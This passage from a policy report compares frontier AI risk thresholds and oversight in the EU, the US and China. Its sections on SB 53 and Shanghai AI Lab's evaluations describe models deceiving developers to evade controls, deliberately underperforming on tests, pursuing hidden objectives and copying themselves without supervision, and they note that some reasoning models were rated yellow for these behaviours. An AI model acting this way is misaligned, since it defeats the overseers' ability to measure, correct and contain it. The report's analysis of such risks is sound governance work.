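As written, the text could therefore allow AISI, its American counterpart or a private laboratory in either country to qualify. The developer would attach the foreign report to its own and explain why it chose that evaluator. The EU can thus already take in foreign test data one model at a time, without a treaty. The AI Office does not have to agree with the results, and a foreign test of cyber ability would not cover the other three risks.

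According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Office plans to score evaluators on qualification and independence. In July 2026 it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations, who broadly welcomed it but raised concerns. The Office's views may still change. Published scoring criteria would let a foreign institute check in advance whether the Office was likely to take its work seriously.

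Companies may redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws that bind them require it. A US developer whose model had undergone classified testing for weapons risks might therefore have to leave out the most important results.

Article 39 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, provides a more formal route, but it does not cover general-purpose models. It lets a testing body outside the EU do the work of a "notified body" if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Notified bodies certify certain high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. General-purpose models need no certificate from a notified body; the developer assesses the risk and the AI Office supervises.

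A foreign body authorized under Article 39 could certify a high-risk product built on a frontier model, but the certificate would not show that the model's systemic risks were acceptable. An agreement to accept foreign tests of frontier models would need a different legal basis. Even product certification is some way off, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

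### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid part of the work by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, which the chapter calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

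A new model passes the comparison if it meets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also have no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A model that passes for a given risk needs no external evaluator for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

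This equivalence is between models, and it offers little to a foreign regulator. A new model that had passed only an American or Chinese assessment could not serve as a reference, because it would not have completed the European process. Models from before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the code's assessment. Most developers could not use a rival's model, because they would need all the information required to assess it in full, including its parameters, and open weights provide only part of that.

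Foreign models do affect duties under the chapter's security rules. A developer need not follow these rules for a model that is less capable than an existing open-weight model. If a Chinese company releases a strong open-weight model, the code may therefore no longer require a European or American company to protect a weaker one from theft.

### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list. The more than 180 organizations that Xinhua mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

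The safety chapter matters only to companies with systemic-risk models, so some signatures have more practical effect than others. Mistral signed, but it had not published a framework under the Seoul commitments. If its models fall into the systemic-risk class, the AI Office should hold a Mistral framework that other governments have never seen.

Companies that did not sign still have to comply with Article 55 if they offer such models in the EU. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission also draws on the code when it assesses these companies' alternative methods of compliance. The Commission could therefore use the chapter to assess Meta or a Chinese developer even if neither has agreed to it.

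### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, access and test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains on WSGR Data Advisor. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those talks fail.

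According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

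In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, that urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. At that point, requests for information were still the strongest measure the Commission was publicly known to have taken.

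Staffing limits what the Office can check for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

The Commission had not revised the safety chapter by November 2026. It has published material on how to interpret the existing text, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk.

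### Can anyone compare self-set tiers?

Critics object that the AI Office enforces definitions that companies wrote themselves and that are hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so it was unclear whether the model could have done them, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes. That is cautious, but another developer could count them as failures. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 30, it scores 70% under the first rule and 40% under the second, so whether it reaches a tier set at 50% depends on the scoring rule.

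GovAI finds the same problem in biology, where companies' methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a clear link from each capability threshold to a named response. Some of the nine would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

Together, the chairs' statement and the chapter's recitals suggest a reply to this objection, although the statement does not address it directly. The best methods for making these models safe are still changing, so a fixed test could soon be out of date. The chapter instead requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so the standard rises as the science improves. The chairs also wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point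 for global standards.

The reply is convincing for test methods, where a common format can follow once researchers know what works. It is less convincing for where to set a tier, because better science cannot settle how much help to an attacker is too much, and the chapter leaves that decision to the developer first. The AI Office can compare developers' answers and press companies whose answers differ too much from the rest, but it needs enough staff to verify what they report.

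Martino Lena proposes that the next revision include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such judgments. Each company would record its decision and reasons at every point but would remain free to decide as it chose. The tiers would still differ, but a regulator in London or Washington with access to the entries would know whether refusals counted as successes in a European score before relying on it.

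## The United States: federal guidance, voluntary testing and state definitions of catastrophe

The United States has several definitions of a dangerous model, and different officials control each one. NIST's draft guidance lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for hacking ability, while California and New York define catastrophe by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. A foreign government that wants to align its definitions with American ones must first choose which to match.

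### NIST's guidance on misuse

The second draft of AI 800-1, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary guidance for developers on deliberate misuse of their models. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the production of child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It leaves out accidents, so harm a model caused without being misused would be outside its scope.

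Before training a model, the developer lists threat profiles that each describe who might misuse the model, what malicious task they would attempt, how the model would help and how harm would follow. The developer breaks each attack into a sequence of tasks and works out which ones the model could make easier, since many depend on materials, equipment or access that no model can supply. The developer may need several profiles for one ability, because a criminal gang and a foreign state would use the same skill at finding software flaws in different ways.

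The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Only the marginal risk counts, meaning the risk the model adds beyond that from tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. Suppose that extortionists find a flaw in a victim's software 20% of the time, break in through half of the flaws they find and get paid after half of the break-ins, so that 5% of attacks succeed. A new model that helped them find flaws 60% of the time would raise the success rate to 15%. But if a model already on sale let them find flaws 50% of the time, attackers would already succeed 12.5% of the time, and the new model would add only 2.5 percentage points. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of $1 million per success, its marginal risk would be $5 million a year, compared with $20 million if measured against attackers without AI.

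NIST changed its advice on what a developer should do with such an estimate. In the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it recommended that developers identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and set a risk threshold for each threat profile. The second draft dropped that practice. Developers now match expected capabilities with safeguards and consider the risk in light of "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect their legal duties. They still record why a release was within those tolerances, but none of the draft's practices involves setting a numerical or verbal limit beforehand. A developer with the $5 million estimate could follow the second draft without first deciding whether its limit was $1 million or $50 million.

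The advice on measurement is more definite. Evaluators should elicit the model's full ability and allow for attackers who have more time or money than the evaluators do. Red teams, who act as attackers, should try to get around the safeguards. The developer then assesses the residual risk and considers a margin of safety, which should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. The European code has similar rules on elicitation and margins, so American and European testers could agree on much of how to test a model even if they disagree on how much risk to accept.

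Comments on the second draft were due by 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Both drafts rely partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Foreign regulators can use the drafts' method, but they can't treat the text as a settled American position.

### What CAISSI tests

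CAISI succeeded the institute that wrote AI 800-1. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and has assessed Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and in May 2026 the center announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

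Much of what the center has published since AI 800-1 concerns measurement. NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, on statistical models for analysing benchmark results, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark under a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. An agency would still have to decide which DualChem score was too high. The focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for the center in March were the adoption, security and protection of American AI, the international environment for it, and competition with China, and did not include setting such limits.

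CAISSI's mandate and questions about its independence could make foreign governments cautious about relying on it. NIST says the mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the American body that foreign testers would work with most closely also has the job of resisting some of their governments' rules. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, said that CAISSI staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Before accepting the center's data, a foreign government would want to know whether that office could delay or change a result.

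### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA Director must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security and science officials. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISSI, has only a consulting role in designing the benchmarking process.

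A covered frontier model is one that reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and that level is not public. The order sets no compute threshold, no baseline for measuring uplift and no level of expected harm. As worded, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking.

The order also set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Because the partners also get the model before the public does, the government may see it well over a month before public release. An earlier draft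 would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The NSA's threshold only determines which models the framework covers. Crossing it does not trigger any required safeguard or halt under the order, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A Seoul threshold, by contrast, marks a risk the company has promised not to take.

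The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers will find it hard to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Foreign evaluators are in a worse position because they can't check whether their own tests measure the same ability as the NSA's, or tell which of their results the NSA would consider important.

### From a voluntary framework to case-by-case approval

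Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and a White House official said it was ready by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would receive the details, which left US allies unsure what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

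Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to people briefed on the framework, a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. An open-weight model with the same hacking ability as a covered model would be exempt, even though its developer could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

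Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that sources still did not know how developers should approach the government, who would review the models or how to define the covered ones. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the White House's decision to stop asking to see new models first would not be enough to secure AISI's access to them.

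The administration also restricted models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and in early July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that together they amount to licensing. The think tank, a frequent critic of the president, accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the secrecy and wants mandatory disclosure and court review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also described the programme as de facto licensing.

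These restrictions do not contradict the order's wording. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The government can therefore reject licensing in the order and still restrict a model through export controls.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public. In the summer of 2026, then, whether an American model was acceptable depended on case-by-case decisions by senior officials, which an outsider could not have predicted even with a full set of test results.

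Outside auditors may soon add more evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An audit could be more useful to foreign regulators if they knew which standard the auditor had applied.

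### California's definition of catastrophe

California's definitions are set out in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers below that revenue threshold must still publish basic information about their frontier models and report serious incidents.

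Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
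- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes some very costly harms. Ten separate attacks costing $200 million each would not count, although they would cost $2 billion in total. A cyberattack on a hospital network might also fall outside the definition if a gang used the model as an adviser but directed every step itself, because people would be overseeing the model. The NSA's benchmark is presumably meant to detect the ability that would make such an attack possible.

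SB 53 also uses a different baseline from NIST's. It excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Advice that attackers could otherwise get only from a rival's AI model still counts in California, whereas under AI 800-1 its availability from that model would reduce the new model's marginal risk. In the extortion example, the $20 million figure is closer to California's approach and the $5 million figure to NIST's.

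Like OpenAI's and xAI's definitions of severe harm, the statute specifies no probability. It also leaves companies to set the capability thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must follow that framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Stelling and colleagues found companies weakening their Seoul commitments without a clear reason, which could now be unlawful in California.

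Like the EU's code, SB 53 holds companies to thresholds they set themselves. But it does not let any state agency order a model off the market, which the European Commission can do.

### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 brought most of it into line with SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

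| Element | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, with a separate rule for models distilled from these | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
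| Casualties | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on release | None | If release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

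California and New York harmonized their definitions without a treaty or a joint institution because New York's legislators could copy California's existing statute. In exchange for the shared definition, New York gave up the only rule in either law that would have banned releasing a model because of its risk. It kept its shorter reporting deadline, so a company can use one definition of catastrophe in both states and still have to report the same incident by different deadlines.

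### When a federal rule can replace a state one

SB 53 also contains an equivalence clause that applies only to incident reporting. Developers normally must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

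The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California. If a developer declares to the Office that it intends to use the federal standard, the state treats compliance with that standard as compliance with its own reporting rules.

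California keeps control in two ways. A company that fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53, so the state can penalize it for not following federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary. The Office must also withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions. The federal government doesn't have to recognize California's rules in return.

Drafters of an international arrangement could borrow the clause's tested wording for judging equivalence, making it conditional and ending it, although the clause's practical value depends on a suitable federal standard. In September 2026, according to Axios, the White House framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, so California had little to designate. The clause does not cover foreign laws, and it does not let a federal test replace a developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk. Equivalence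 is easier to judge for reporting than for testing, because officials can compare deadlines and lists of incidents on paper.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it in early December 2026, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A federal body could then reach a verdict of its own, based on a power that Congress had specifically granted. They differ in how much they would take threshold-setting away from developers:

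- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers' own thresholds would probably remain the usual test until the regulator stepped in to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator would therefore have to decide what was acceptable for every such model, including those it let through.
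- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A limit of that kind would restrict the size of the step from one model to the next, so two governments would also have to agree on the starting point. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers could face a federal threshold as well as the definitions in California and New York.

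### Who could bind the United States

Congress has the clearest power to set a lasting national definition of catastrophe. It could write one into a statute or authorize a regulator to adopt one, and it could also replace the states' definitions. The president could negotiate a treaty, but it would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present and might require further legislation before American courts could apply it.

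The president can act faster alone, using an executive order or an agreement with another government to direct the NSA and CAISI to use a shared definition. But a later president could reverse either one, and companies would not generally have to adopt the definition unless existing law let an agency impose it. The administration has also tried to reduce the states' role. According to the Hoover Institution, the administration issued an order in December 2025 that sought to preempt state AI laws, and a legislative framework in March 2026 that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and Congress has not enacted the standard.

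The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but California could copy a foreign definition into its own law, as New York copied California's. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and align with federal law where that serves the statute's purposes. The legislature would still have to adopt the changes, and this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

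Exchanging test data requires much less authority. CAISI could agree on a protocol with AISI and share results without waiting for Congress, if the developers consented and the unpublished framework did not forbid it. But it could not promise that the NSA Director, the officials who run export controls or California's Attorney General would act on the results.

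## China: red lines, yellow lines and official risk grading

China's red and yellow lines for frontier models come from researchers, who cannot make companies follow them. The state committee that writes cybersecurity standards has its own framework, which grades risk differently. Chinese companies have also made joint safety promises, but they publish few test results. Anyone matching a foreign threshold to a Chinese one therefore has to know who wrote the Chinese document and whom it binds.

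| Document | Publisher | Force | How it marks a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (first version July 2025, version 2.0 July 2026) | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | None | Red and yellow lines, three zones |
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | AI Industry Alliance | Voluntary promise by companies | No common threshold |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (version 2.0 September 2025, version 3.0 September 2026) | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Official guidance | Risk grades that depend partly on how people use the system |
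| Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2024, a national standard since November 2025) | TC260 | Regulators use them when reviewing public services | Pass rates for a service's answers |

Two of these documents have a version 2.0, published ten months apart, so China's "Framework 2.0" is ambiguous without the publisher's name.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety. Their framework sorts risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. EU law counts help with weapons and cyberattacks as systemic risks, whereas the Chinese framework classes hacking as misuse and problems such as several AI agents colluding as systemic.

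The framework combines three factors to judge how a harm could come about. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to version 2.0, defines the deployment environment as the setting in which people use the model, including the regulations and oversight that apply there. It defines the threat source as whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a misaligned model or a careless operator, and the enabling capability as the ability that makes the harm possible. Assessors pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

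A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to that outcome and serves as an early warning. For example, if the red line were a city's hospitals losing their computer systems, the yellow line might be a criminal gang (threat source) running a downloaded model without supervision (deployment environment) to write working attack code (enabling capability). Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

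The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In version 2.0, controlled deployment includes checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the developer's interface and overseeing where customers use the model. Developers suspend development of a red-zone model, its deployment or both until they have adequately reduced the risk.

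A developer in the red zone can resume work once its safeguards are good enough, so the framework is closer to the Seoul commitments than its wording suggests.

A red line is an outcome, so evaluators cannot observe it in a laboratory test. Two evaluators could agree on a model's score and on the outcome to prevent, yet disagree about whether the score puts the model in the red zone.

### What the evaluations found

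Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework's first version to 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series), nine were American and one was French.

| Area | What the tests measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Getting into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
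| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and reasoning; refusals | Evaluators could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
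| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the set objective while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

The evaluators left collusion without a zone because they could not judge it from the abilities of a single model.

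For persuasion, they looked for "significant shifts in human or model opinions". For self-replication, the model had to deploy "a complete, functional replica of itself", including its weights, software and running environment. Neither description contains a number. Two testers could fairly easily check whether they agreed that a copy was complete, but they would have to decide in advance how large a shift in opinion counted as significant.

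The labels can also mislead a foreign reader. The table's entry on AI research concerns hidden objectives, whereas OpenAI's self-improvement threshold concerns how quickly AI advances the field. A green rating from Shanghai therefore would not show that a model was below OpenAI's threshold. In biology and chemistry, the tests of hazardous knowledge measured both what a model knew and how often it refused to share it. Outsiders would need separate figures for the two, because refusals are a safeguard.

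The verdicts about "most" models also need careful reading, because the sample mixed strong models with weak ones. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, scores ranged from 4.9 for Meta's smallest Llama model to 61.2 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The exceptions in deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A regulator concerned with frontier models should give those exceptions more weight than the majority. Shanghai AI Lab also found that safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

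To test general abilities, the laboratory used OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation platform, and Inspect, open-source software that the UK's AISI developed. Chinese and British evaluators thus already share some software without any agreement between their governments. This makes a test easier to repeat, although evaluators still choose the tasks, the prompts and the passing score.

Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) appeared in February and covers five areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The cyber scenarios are more complex than before, and the persuasion tests cover how newly released models influence one another. The work on uncontrolled AI research and development concerns "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their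 own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce these risks.

Biological and chemical risks, where the 2025 verdict was least certain, are not among the five areas. Concordia AI tracks them on a separate monitoring platform, which covers models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it is the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own benchmark, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents as a tool for evaluating frontier risks. Chinese testers would therefore have to reconcile several risk lists before they could offer a foreign government a single national result.

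### Lower thresholds for open weights

Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, but several of the framework's yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer controlling access. Concordia AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) addressed this in the companion framework of November 2026, which mainly recommends that an open-weight model count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

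Tse and colleagues give two main reasons for assessing open-weight models differently from closed ones. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model in any setting, and skilled users can modify it. A well-resourced team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result, which gives ordinary users a dangerous version they didn't need the skill to make. Developers should therefore assess what such a team could extract from an open-weight model through fine-tuning, while a closed model can be assessed with its provider's safeguards in place.

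Suppose the yellow line on a hacking test is 50 tasks out of 100. A model completes 40 tasks as supplied by its developer and 60 after experts fine-tune it. It could stay in the green zone if the developer offered it only through its own servers, but it would enter the yellow zone if released with open weights. The developer might also have to lower the yellow line to leave a wider safety margin. A foreign government reading the model's rating would need to know which form of release it applied to.

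Existing safeguards give little reason for a narrower margin. Some training methods aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but researchers have defeated leading ones by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data has proved more durable, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

The companion also adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threat sources and capabilities together exceed what society can absorb. Better cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA could therefore make the same model acceptable later, or acceptable in one country and not in another. This is reasonable for a service that operates in one country, but an open-weight release reaches every country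 at once. The companion refers to "the receiving society" but does not specify whose resilience should count. A developer that judged by China's defences could release a model too dangerous for a country with weaker ones.

A developer can openly release the full weights of a green-zone model if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others have modified it. Options for a yellow-zone model include releasing it in stages, giving access only to vetted researchers, and offering it through a hosted service while assessment of the weights continues. The developer does not release a red-zone model until it has been re-evaluated. If a model enters the red zone after its release, the developer cannot recall the weights, so hosting platforms and other defenders have to respond.

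Developers judge the added risk of a release against existing tools and closed models, so the baseline rises with each new model. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold.

They use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai held back the model's weights in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

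Three of the companion's eight contributors work at Z.ai, so the company is now publicly associated with a method for setting thresholds. The document gives recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to particular limits. It also leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

### What companies have promised and published

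In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles what companies promised at Seoul, but the Chinese text did not ask companies to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, so it contains no threshold for a foreign evaluator to test against.

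The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, helps run the alliance. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a survey of AI safety governance, describes defences as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult, and concludes that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action.

Individual companies had not filled the gap by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers that November and found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no public safety framework.

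Published test results are rare as well. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested other models privately. The count also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model from 2026, so it is a better measure of disclosure habits than of how carefully companies test their most capable systems. Even so, a foreign government that wanted to accept Chinese developers' test data would often find none published.

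### The official framework and its risk grades

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has more legal standing than a research paper but less than a regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a governance "toolbox" and not hard law.

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, gave much more attention to catastrophic risks, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility of AI developing self-awareness and escaping human control. It required ultimate human control in an appendix and added a principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website, according to China Daily.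 *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

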